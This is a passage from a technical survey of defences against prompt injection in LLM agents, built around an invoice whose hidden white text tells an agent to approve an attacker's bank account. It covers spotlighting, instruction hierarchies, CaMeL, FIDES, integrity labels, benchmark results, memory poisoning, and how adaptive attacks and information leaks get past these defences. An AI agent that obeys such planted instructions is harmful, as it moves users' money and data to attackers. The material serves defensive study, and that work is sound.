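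Ma and colleagues make the best case for this approach. They trust a value only if it comes from the user's own request and identity, an authenticated source that the user named, or the user's protected records. If a rule required account numbers to come from the request or the records, the agent would refuse to pay the new account, however persuasive the supplier's e-mail was. A supplier that had really changed banks would have to wait for payment until somebody confirmed the change by another route, which a careful accounts office would require even without an agent.

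The objection is largely right, because most of the difficulties with the invoice concern what the agent may do with text of known origin, and the first label can safely default to Low. Seip and colleagues add that their question of who could have changed the text has a definite answer, so labels are reproducible. It is much harder to agree on whether a passage could carry an attack.

Labelling text by the channel it arrived through still leaves some choices open. Maria named Paul's message, and Paul is an authenticated source. If the task's rule accepts values from the source she named, and the labelling software credits the whole message to Paul, the supplier's account number in the forwarded e-mail is accepted. To prevent this, the software has to recognise the forwarded e-mail as someone else's text, so it still has to handle messages with several authors.

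Protected records also stay trustworthy only if the agent writes nothing doubtful into them. Ma and colleagues require every value in such a record to come from the platform itself or to have passed the check on its origin. The white line on the invoice is an instruction to make the kind of change that this condition must prevent. If the agent obeyed it once without such a check, the new account would be on the approved list and would match the company's own records the next time the supplier sent a bill.

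## Teaching the model to respect trust labels, 2024 to 2026

Even if the software around the company's agent correctly labels the supplier's invoice as untrusted, the agent still reads every line, including the one in white text at the foot of the page. If the label doesn't change how the model treats the text, the agent may still add the new account to the approved list. Since 2024, developers have tried to put the label into the model's context, and most have also trained the model to obey it.

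### Marking untrusted text

The method that takes the least work needs no training. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) call it *spotlighting* in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The application alters any text it fetched from outside before adding it to the context. Its standing instructions explain the alteration and tell the model not to obey anything written that way. The method relies on the model's existing tendency to follow instructions.

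The Microsoft team tested three kinds of alteration:

- *Delimiting* puts a symbol before and after the outside text.
- *Datamarking* replaces every space with a special character, so the white line might begin "Add^this^account^to".
- *Encoding* rewrites the whole text in a notation such as base64, which a capable model can read directly.

Delimiting fails against an attacker who knows the symbols and types a fake closing mark. Datamarking is harder to escape because the mark appears throughout the text. The application can also choose a character that ordinary text never contains and delete any copies already in the untrusted text before adding its own.

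For their main test, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with an injected instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without protection, about 60% of the injections worked. A plain warning in the instructions made little difference, and delimiters halved the rate. Datamarking reduced the rate to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. For answering questions about the document, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. GPT-4 with datamarking followed 1.0% of the injections in that task. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding lowered them badly. GPT-4 scored well with encoded text on most tests.

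Hines and colleagues think datamarking works because it constantly signals the text's origin to the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google inserted a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of e-mails. Google's experience with its Gemini models suggests that the markers instead helped mainly by breaking up the words that trigger an injection, while leaving the text clear enough to summarise. If so, the model was not really responding to a label, and an attack whose wording survived the breaks would presumably remain effective.

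### Ranking the sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with the kernel's privileges. To fix this, the team at OpenAI ranked text by the type of message it arrives in. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's earlier outputs and tool results. The software that assembles the context assigns these types, and the model receives them as special markers between messages.

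The rank matters only when instructions conflict. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is *aligned*, meaning that it fits the higher-ranked ones. An instruction is *misaligned* if it opposes the higher-ranked ones or has nothing to do with the task. The model should ignore such an instruction, or refuse to continue if it can't do the task while ignoring it. For example, a car dealer's assistant should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

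The team made training examples for both cases:

1. For aligned instructions, a language model wrote a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. The team put the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top.
2. For misaligned instructions, the team added a conflicting instruction at a low rank. It trained the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing that instruction.

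For web pages, the team treated every instruction as misaligned. It trained a second model to write injections, rewarding that model whenever an injection confused the target model, and placed the injections in search results. The target model then learned to give the answer it would have given if the results had contained no injections. An agent that treated Paul's message this way would ignore the white line, but it would also ignore the supplier's harmless request to quote reference 4471.

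Wallace and colleagues applied this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a copy given the same further training without these examples. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. The two models had comparable scores on general ability. The trained model refused more harmless requests in two tests, where the team had designed the requests to look like attacks or to probe the system message. The team expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

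*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations near the top more heavily in training. It calls the hierarchy a lattice and describes the rule that tool results must not override the platform's safety rules as "no write up". In Biba's terms, however, a tool result is an object and writes nothing. The model reads text of every rank and keeps its own level, as under the ring policy.

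A ranking is also a lattice with a single chain of levels and no categories, whereas Lipner's scheme relied mostly on categories. The supplier's invoice and a random web page are both tool results, so they have the same rank. A rule based on rank alone therefore cannot allow the invoice to set the payment reference without also allowing the web page to set it.

### Text without authority

OpenAI allows for such differences through delegation. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives each instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Other content, including tool results, quoted text, attached files, images and the model's own earlier messages, has no authority, and the model should treat any instruction in it as information. These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*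 describe an August 2026 revision, but the changes they list concern other subjects, such as how models should talk with teenagers.

The application sets the type of each message, so nothing in the invoice can turn a tool result into a user's request. OpenAI also advises developers to put outside text in blocks reserved for untrusted text or, if that isn't possible, in a data format such as JSON. But if Maria pasted Paul's message into her own request without quotation marks, the model would have to work out where the pasted text begins and ends. It would then be assigning the label itself, based partly on text that an attacker may have written.

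An instruction with authority can give some authority to text that otherwise has none. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a shop's assistant to use a customer's stated preferences for style only. The assistant should then use the closing phrase the customer likes, but not offer the free shipping that the same text demands. Delegation can also be implicit, as when a programmer asks for a new feature and expects the assistant to follow the instructions in the project's files. In these cases, the assistant should ignore what is clearly unrelated to the task and follow what is clearly intended and low-risk. It should ask when an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects.

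These rules suit Maria's invoice quite well. The reference number is clearly intended and harmless, so the agent should quote it. The change of bank may be genuine but could cost the company a lot of money, so the agent should ask her. The white line has nothing to do with paying one bill, so the agent should ignore it. A careful clerk would probably do the same. But a sentence's authority now depends on how the model interprets it, and a cleverly worded invoice can influence that interpretation.

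### Separate channels and separate representations

*StruQ* (2024) borrows the idea behind parameterised queries. The developer's program passes its instructions and the outside data separately to a front end, which combines them in a fixed format. The program labels text by choosing which part to put it in. *StruQ* starts with a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions and trains it to follow only those in the instruction part. Unlike a database, the model still receives both parts as one sequence, so the separation depends on what it learned.

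*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the two parts but changes the training. It starts with a model that already follows instructions and trains it on pairs of answers to the same input, a method called *preference optimisation*. Training makes the answer that follows the developer's instruction more probable and the answer that follows the injected instruction less probable. *SecAlign* reports that computer-optimised attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time against undefended models in two settings, and that its training cut their success rate to less than a quarter of the rate against *StruQ*.

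*ASIDE* (2025) changes how the model represents the text. A language model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Normally, "pay" has the same embedding in Maria's request as in an invoice. *ASIDE* rotates the embedding by 90° if the token belongs to the data. This turns each pair of numbers (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*), which loses no information but gives every token in the data a different embedding from the same token in an instruction.

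Software applies the rotation according to which part of the input the text came from, so whoever supplied the text could not undo it with a fake closing mark. This delivers the label reliably, but the model still has to learn from training what the label means.

### An early measurement of separation

Comparing such methods requires a measure of how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed one and tested nine models of the time. The results are out of date because current models are much more capable, but *ASIDE* uses the same test.

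They treat a model *g* as a function of two inputs, instructions and data. Let *s* be a task, *d* the data for it and *x* a *probe*, meaning a short instruction unrelated to the task. The separation score is the average over many such triples of

*D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))*,

where *D* measures how much two distributions of possible answers differ. In the first term the probe is in the data, and in the second it is among the instructions. A model that simply joined its two inputs would give the same answers in both cases and score zero.

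Nobody can compute this score exactly, because a model has far too many possible answers. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge whether a statement about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. They call such a word a *witness* and count two things:

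- *utility* is the share of all cases in which the witness appears when the probe is among the instructions;
- *empirical separation* is the share of those successful cases in which the witness does not appear when the probe is in the data.

Their dataset, SEP, has 9,160 items. The team wrote 30 general tasks and 100 pairs of probes and witnesses by hand, and used GPT-4 to produce 300 narrower tasks with matching instructions and data. They randomly placed each probe at the beginning or end of the text. They put instructions in the system message and data in the user's message.

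They then tried several ways to improve the results. *Prompt engineering* meant telling the model which part to obey, using the wording that worked best on a separate set of examples. *Fine-tuning* meant training the model further. The fine-tuning results below are for preference optimisation, which gave the best separation. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Separation: unaided | Separation: prompt engineering | Separation: fine-tuning | Utility: unaided | Utility: prompt engineering | Utility: fine-tuning |
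|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | not tested | 83.3 | 96.6 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 | 89.5 | not tested | 79.2 | 83.2 | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 51.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 69.2 |
| Average of the seven models other than GPT | 37.5 | 52.6 | 95.5 | 67.8 | 62.3 | 50.0 |

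Of the probes that Phi-3-mini could answer when they were given as instructions, it also answered almost 87% when they appeared in the data, if unaided. Larger or newer models in the same family tended to be worse at separating instructions from data, perhaps because they could do the task and answer the probe at once. Fine-tuning raised separation above 90% for all seven models but lowered their average utility by almost 18 percentage points.

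GPT-4 did best after prompt engineering, although helping to write the dataset may have given it an advantage. Its published rates imply that it still answered about 400 probes it had been instructed only to process.

Zverev and colleagues suspected that a real solution would require changing the model's architecture. *ASIDE* offers some support for this, because its models separate instructions from data better than similarly useful ordinary models. However, its tests cover only single exchanges, while an agent works through many steps.

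The probes are harmless questions, so the score measures a confusion that attackers can exploit, not how well the model resists attacks. The score also counts every instruction in the data as one the model should ignore, so a model with a perfect score might never quote reference 4471.

### Success rates in later tests

A defence's measured success rate depends heavily on who tests it. The original work on the two-channel methods reported that optimised attacks succeeded 4% of the time against *StruQ* and never against *SecAlign*. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) repeated the test on the released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with more varied tasks and injections. The same type of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against *StruQ* on both sets of tasks tested, and 72% against *SecAlign* on one of them. More generally, adaptive testing,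 in which the attacker takes the defence into account, has lowered the reported strength of such defences.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* also questions whether these methods preserve a model's usefulness. In a direct comparison with the undefended model, the *StruQ* version had a win rate of 36.42%. Two equally useful models would each win about half the time.

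More recent figures from OpenAI measure something broader, compliance with its Model Spec. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short conversations to test 225 points in the spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of one to seven, and an answer passed if its median grade was at least six. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, in 87%.

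The conversations cover everything from honesty to writing style, so these percentages don't measure resistance to prompt injection. Guo and Wolfe used simple, everyday requests without tricks, and they left out agents because OpenAI tests those separately. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the conversations are not weighted by importance or by how often such cases occur. The scores suggest that a model can learn a written rule and still break it in ordinary use, but Maria can't use them to estimate how often the white line on an invoice would succeed.

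### A learned habit is not a reference monitor

Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough to verify. The model that has to follow the trust labels cannot come close to meeting these requirements, though the software that assigns the labels could.

An invoice can't change the model's weights, but its text is part of the input the model uses to decide whether to follow the invoice's instructions. The model makes no separate check each time a sentence might influence an action. Training makes some responses more likely than others, and unusual wording may not produce the trained response. No one can verify that the model will obey the label for every possible text.

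Even a low failure rate adds up. Take the 1.0% that Hines and colleagues measured for GPT-4 with datamarking, and suppose that a fraudster sends 100 different invoices, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it against other companies with the same model. Biba's monitor, by contrast, applies the same rule every time, so it denies a forbidden access no matter how often someone tries.

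### The developers' reply

Developers don't claim that training is enough by itself. Wallace and colleagues present it as a complement to other protections, such as asking the user to approve certain actions. They compare it to browser warnings about unsafe sites and filters for phishing messages, which are incomplete but which few people would want to do without. Developers also argue that the drawbacks are small. Spotlighting needs no training, and the instruction hierarchy left general ability almost unchanged, although the results for fine-tuning in Zverev and colleagues' test and for *StruQ* show that some methods have larger drawbacks.

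This is a good reply for most of what an agent does. Reducing successful injections from 60% to 3% prevents much harm, especially from attackers who try a standard phrase and move on. It should also help with what Hines and colleagues call accidental injections, where an honest sender writes an instruction for a human reader and the model carries it out. Training can also teach a model to tell the payment reference from the white line, which is impossible with a label based only on origin.

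The reply is weaker for the payment itself, because one success may be all the fraudster needs. The company therefore also needs a check in ordinary code that can refuse the payment whatever the model decides. But if that check asks Maria to approve every invoice, she may soon approve them without looking. OpenAI warns of this habit in the Model Spec and advises against asking users to confirm trivial actions.

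## Enforcing integrity labels outside the model, 2023 to 2026

Ordinary code can refuse a fraudulent payment only if it has a record of which text could have influenced the payment. Since 2023, researchers have designed software that keeps this record in labels outside the model.

### Two models and a controller

Simon Willison, the software developer who gave prompt injection its name, made an early proposal. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, splits an agent into three parts:

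- The *privileged model* takes the user's requests and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted text.
- The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools. The designer assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment.
- The *controller* is ordinary software. It carries out the privileged model's requests and stores untrusted text under names such as `$VAR1`.

Suppose Maria asks such an agent to pay the invoice that Paul forwarded:

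1. The privileged model requests Paul's latest message. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the amount, account number and reference in `$VAR1`. The controller passes the message to the quarantined model and stores its answers as `$VAR2`, `$VAR3` and `$VAR4`.
3. The privileged model calls the payment tool with those three names. The controller replaces them with the stored values and makes the payment.

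The white line at the foot of the invoice reaches only the quarantined model, which can't add anything to the company's approved list. The payment still includes the reference number, because the privileged model's plan calls for one. Nobody has to decide which of the supplier's instructions are legitimate, because the plan limits what the invoice can affect.

Willison allows one exception to the separation. The quarantined model may answer the privileged one directly if the controller can confirm that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories.

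He calls his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and any mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The design also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so an attacker can try to trick the user into pasting hostile text.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues later pointed out another weakness. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the controller then sends the document there, even though the plan hasn't changed. Maria's payment has the same problem, because the controller pays whatever account number the quarantined model returns.

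### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues' answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Maria's request, the program might look like this:

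```
message = get_latest_message(sender="Paul")
bill = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the amount, account and reference in [message]",
    output_schema=Bill)
pay(bill.amount, bill.account, bill.reference)
```

The model writes this program before the message is fetched. A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program and attaches a tag, called a *capability*, to each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes capabilities as recording where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also tracks which values the program derived from which others, so it treats `bill.account` as coming from the message.

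Before each tool call, a policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny". The company could always allow `get_latest_message`, but allow `pay` only if the account number comes from its own records or Maria approves it. It could leave the reference unrestricted.

Because capabilities identify sources instead of ranking them, a policy can let an invoice set the payment reference without letting a random web page set it, which a ranking of message types can't do. But Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that writing and maintaining these policies is a burden on users.

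*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to CaMeL's use of Python, arguing that the language's flexible types and error handling make programs hard to analyse before they run, which prevents strong guarantees about information flow.

A plan written in advance can't respond to what the agent finds. Suppose Paul's note says the supplier has sent a corrected invoice in another message to replace the attached one. A clerk would look for the new invoice, but the program has no step for that search.

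### The labels in FIDES

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Manuel Costa and colleagues at Microsoft describe FIDES, an agent designed to plan as it goes. Its planner is a language model that receives the result of each step before choosing the next.

In the simplest version, data are either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the order is T ⊑ U. Untrusted data are at the top, as in Sandhu's reversed drawing of Biba's model. When two pieces of data are combined, the result gets the least upper bound (⊔) of their labels, so T ⊔ U = U, the same result as taking the minimum in Biba's notation. Adding two secrecy labels gives the same four combinations as in Sandhu's drawing.

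An integrity label can also be the set of people who might have written the data. If Ann or Paul might have written one text, and Paul or the supplier another, then the label on a text that combines the two includes all three. A secrecy label can be the set of people allowed to read the data, and the label on a combined text then includes only those allowed to read both originals.

Software around each tool labels data as the tool reads it. It can label a whole result or each field separately, so an authenticated sender's address may be trusted while the body of the message is not. The user's messages and the developer's instructions normally count as trusted and public.

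The labels then spread by fixed rules. The model's answer gets the combined label of everything in its context, following the basic rule for how low labels spread. A tool's result gets the combined label of the decision to call the tool, the arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. Any stored data the tool may have changed gets the same label.

These rules can't correct a bad initial label, such as one that credits the whole forwarded message to Paul. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives tool results low integrity by default. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced a release of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, that included FIDES. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, the deployed version treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label them.

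### What the planner sees and what the check refuses

FIDES protects its planner by hiding data selectively. When a tool returns a result, ordinary code compares the label of each part with that of the planner's context. If a part would make the context less trusted or more secret, the code stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. With Paul's message, the planner might receive his authenticated address and the date, with variable names in place of the subject and body.

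The planner can use a variable in three ways:

- It can pass the variable to a tool without reading it.
- It can ask a quarantined model about the contents. The answer goes into another variable.
- It can *inspect* the variable, which puts the text into its context. The context then takes on the variable's label, and the planner may lose the right to use some tools.

Before a consequential tool call, the code checks the labels. Let *ℓ* be the label of the decision to make the call, and *ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ* the labels of the arguments. Under the strictest integrity policy, the call may proceed only if

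*ℓ* ⊔ *ℓ₁* ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓₙ* = T.

A separate secrecy check requires that every recipient of outgoing data be allowed to read it. A company can also set a looser policy for a specific tool. For a tool that sends messages, it might require trusted recipients and a trusted decision to send, but accept untrusted message text.

Under the strict formula, the code refuses Maria's payment because the account number came from the invoice. If the policy checks only the decision to pay, the payment goes through, because Maria asked for it and the planner never read the invoice. The false account number then passes from a variable to the payment tool. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with policies that did not check arguments, so their results provide little evidence about this kind of fraud.

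### An earlier system and a more permissive rule

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), by Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, had already proposed using integrity labels to protect planning. Their system, *f-secure*, treats tool descriptions and settings as trusted, and outside information that nobody vouches for as untrusted. A planner builds a structured plan from trusted data only, and other components carry out the steps.

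In one test case, an attacker's text makes a model try to send confidential budget figures to the attacker. SecGPT, a rival system, wrongly treats the request as harmless. *f-secure* keeps the attacker's text out of planning but lets the planner load the two trusted budget files it needs. Wu and colleagues proved that their formal model protects the plan. Costa and colleagues object that the actual software still lets untrusted text influence plans indirectly.

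Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) worked on the label of the model's answer. Let the context contain texts *x₁, …, xₙ*. Their method looks for a smaller set *S* of these texts that leads to a similar answer, generates the answer again from *S* alone, and sets

*il(output) = min{il(xᵢ) : xᵢ ∈ S}*.

The final answer can be about as useful as the original and have a better label. However, the method chooses *S* by comparing answers with the one from the full context, and an attacker's text may have influenced that answer. The attacker's text could in principle affect which of the other texts remain, even if the method then drops it.

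Siddiqui and colleagues suggested using their method in agents but did not try it. RTBAS (2025), an agent system by Zhong and colleagues, uses two related methods. One measures which parts of the context the model attended to, and the other asks a language model to judge. Both can be wrong, so the label is only an estimate.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with graded ones that record how much information an answer contains about each source. *GIF* scores influence by slightly altering the numbers that represent a passage and calculating how much the model's next-word probabilities change. Someone must then decide how much influence is acceptable, but a payment can depend on a single word.

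### Results on AgentDojo and WASP

Researchers have tested most of these systems on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Its attacks plant instructions in the data that the agent reads.

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

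Costa and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for FIDES. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The "basic agent" puts every tool result straight into its context. The last row covers tasks that the agent can't plan without learning something from the data.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
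| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Share of tasks whose plan depends on the data | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

In banking, about 56% of tasks have a plan that doesn't depend on the data, and FIDES completed almost that many. Many of the others ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the checks are meant to prevent. In the travel environment, 90% of tasks have such a plan, but GPT-4o often handled the variables badly, which caused most of the failures. With the stronger model o1, the completion rate there rose from 41% to 68%.

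When attackers planted instructions, the basic agent without checks carried out 152 of them. FIDES without checks carried out 21, because the planner could inspect hostile text and obey it. With the checks on, the team counted none. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the team inspected them and decided that none was real. In such cases, the checks had stopped the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had changed only some text.

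The labels in these tests would be hard to match in practice. The team marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, but a company has to assign labels before it knows where an attack will come from.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that comparing task completion alone is unfair to systems that check labels. In practice, agents without label checks normally ask a person to approve consequential actions, and benchmarks ignore those interruptions. They therefore count the approvals each agent needs. With o3-mini, an agent that sought approval for every consequential action needed about 48 over its completed tasks. The same agent needed about 32 if it asked only when a label check failed, and FIDES needed about 19.

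Prudentia is a version of FIDES that gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid steps the checks would block. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it cut the number of approvals from 36.8 to 19.2 but completed slightly fewer tasks overall.

On *WASP*, a benchmark for agents that use websites, attacks diverted a basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The benchmark suits Prudentia's design well because its two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, don't require the agent to read what other people wrote.

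The attacks in these benchmarks are also fixed in advance, and trained defences that did very well against fixed attacks later failed against adaptive ones. Praneeth Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a security company, therefore wrote an adaptive attack against Progent, which checks tool calls against permission rules but does not label data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced task completion from 45.2% to 27.1%. The team tested one small model with one handwritten attack, which may have been weak, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. They mention a re-test of CaMeL and Progent on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, which found that in realistic tasks the right policies were difficult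 to assign and the systems blocked too much.

### What the guarantees leave out

A label check governs actions, so it doesn't prevent a false answer. Suppose Maria asks for a summary of the week's mail, and one message contains an instruction to leave out any reminder about unpaid bills. The quarantined model may follow it. No tool call breaks a rule, but Maria gets a misleading summary and may act on it. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from CaMeL's goals. *SPA* also checks labels before showing text to the user, but a policy strict enough to block the false summary would also block accurate summaries of outside mail. Qu and colleagues treat protection against judgement manipulation and data-flow integrity as separate conditions.

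Agents that track only values have the same gap as simple taint tracking. In an example from *PerMIT*, a user asks an agent to check a vendor's latest message and, if it concerns the overdue invoice, to fetch the vendor's payment history. An attacker can control whether the agent makes that call by writing "invoice overdue" or "already settled" in the message, even though the user typed the call's argument.

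*SPA* covers this case because its labels include the conditions in a plan. Let *pc* be the label of the conditions that led to step *s*, and *x₁, …, xₙ* the values that the step uses. The label for the check is then

*λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)*.

The vendor's message determines *pc*, so the call is untrusted even though its argument isn't. FIDES also labels the decision to make a call. But for secrecy, Costa and colleagues prove only *explicit secrecy*, which covers the direct movement of data. Someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secrets behind its decisions. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had used secret data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a stronger, probabilistic property that covers the effects of conditions,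 but not what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated similar leaks in their own system, CaMeL. In one, an attacker's text causes a program error that reveals information. These leaks resemble the covert channels of the 1970s.

Correct labels also do not guarantee that the planner decides sensibly. In one AgentDojo task, a user wants the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted descriptions of the transactions but left the amounts visible. The planner guessed from a large amount that a transaction was suspicious and changed the password without reading any description. Every label was correct, and the benchmark counted the result as a success.

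### Where endorsement returns

All these systems need endorsement to handle cases such as a new supplier, and the most common form is asking the user. CaMeL can ask Maria before it uses an unfamiliar account number, though frequent questions bring back the risk that she approves without looking.

Kolluri and colleagues reduce approval requests by letting the user endorse a text instead of each action based on it. Suppose an e-mail lists ten jobs. If the planner reads it as untrusted text, the user has to approve ten tool calls. If the user first endorses the e-mail, its label changes to trusted and the agent can do all ten jobs without asking again.

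This saves time, but Maria would be endorsing every line of the e-mail, including any she can't see. If she endorsed the supplier's invoice, the white line would become trusted too, and the agent could change the approved list without asking her again. If she approved each call instead, she would at least see that the agent was about to change the list. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their tests that people reject harmful requests, and they leave the design of a clear approval screen to future work.

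A second form of endorsement limits the answer. FIDES can add a type to each label, ordered by how much information the type can carry:

yes-or-no answer ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

A policy may then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer for a consequential action. For instance, the planner can have an e-mail checked for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if the answer is "yes". One bit can't contain an instruction, but it can still influence what the agent does, as with the supplier's claim that a bill is overdue.

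The type also doesn't record how many answers the planner has received. The least upper bound of two yes-or-no types is still yes-or-no, but ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 cases. A careful policy would therefore also limit the number of questions. The version of FIDES in the main tests did not restrict answers this way, because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

Costa and colleagues mention a third possibility, raising a document's label after a prompt injection detector finds nothing in it. They warn that relying on detectors could weaken the guarantee. If the detector missed an injection, the document containing it would be labelled trusted.

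### Approving what an agent remembers

Endorsement has the longest effect when it concerns an agent's memory or standing instructions, because the agent reuses them in later sessions. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) propose a design for this case in *ClawMMU* but have not yet implemented it. In their example, which resembles Maria's, an agent saves a summary of a forged invoice and uses it weeks later to pay the attacker.

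Ordinary code gives each stored item a level of authority, from "Evidence" for web pages and tool results up to "Policy" for content the owner has approved. Instruction files written by a colleague fall in between. A summary gets the lowest authority of anything that went into it, a rule that Hu and colleagues identify as Biba's low-water mark policy. They count the model as a source with the lowest authority, so whatever it writes starts as Evidence, and an account number it made up can't authorise a payment.

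Only the owner can raise an item's authority, either directly or through an approval given in advance. The owner can also revoke a source. Every item records the version of each source behind it, so if the owner reports an invoice as forged, the code stops treating any summary based on it as trusted. Revoking a source can't recover money the agent has already paid.

Hu and colleagues cite Biba but not Lipner, so the comparison with Lipner here is this report's own. A note written by the model is like a program a developer has finished. It may be useful, but it has no authority over live work, and its author can't give it any. The owner's approval corresponds to a system controller changing a program's label in Lipner's scheme, and an approved standing instruction acts much like production code.

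Lipner applied controls to that step that ClawMMU lacks. He had one group of staff install programs and another audit the installations, whereas the owner of an agent's memory approves items alone. Hu and colleagues list auditing some approvals as an open problem. Lipner's controllers also dealt with finished programs, while an agent may propose several notes in an hour. An owner who approves them in advance won't read them. If Maria approves the note about the supplier's new bank account, the false number gains authority just as the dishonest programmer's extra line did.

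*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* is closer to Lipner in this respect, although it refers to Biba and to Clark and Wilson. Its design requires two independent parties to support a change and logs every decision to allow or deny one. An auditor could use this log to see when the note gained its authority.

### How the designs compare with Biba's policies

Narisetty and colleagues interpret all these systems using Biba's low-water mark policy, which fits some of the designs well. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) keeps a "floating" label that summarises everything the agent has observed, and stops the program with an error if that label is too low for the next action. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes one policy in which an agent that has read untrusted text loses its tools until a new session begins, just as Biba's subjects could recover only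 by being restarted.

The planning models in Willison's design and in CaMeL fit strict integrity better because they never read untrusted text. Another component still has to pass the untrusted values to the tools. In Willison's design, the controller passes them on without checking them, which the ring policy allows a trusted subject to do.

| Design | Nearest of Biba's policies | Main difference from Biba |
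|---|---|---|
| Willison's two models | Strict integrity for the privileged model; ring policy for the controller | An answer from a fixed list may reach the privileged model |
| *f-secure* | Strict integrity for the planner | Untrusted text may still influence the plan indirectly |
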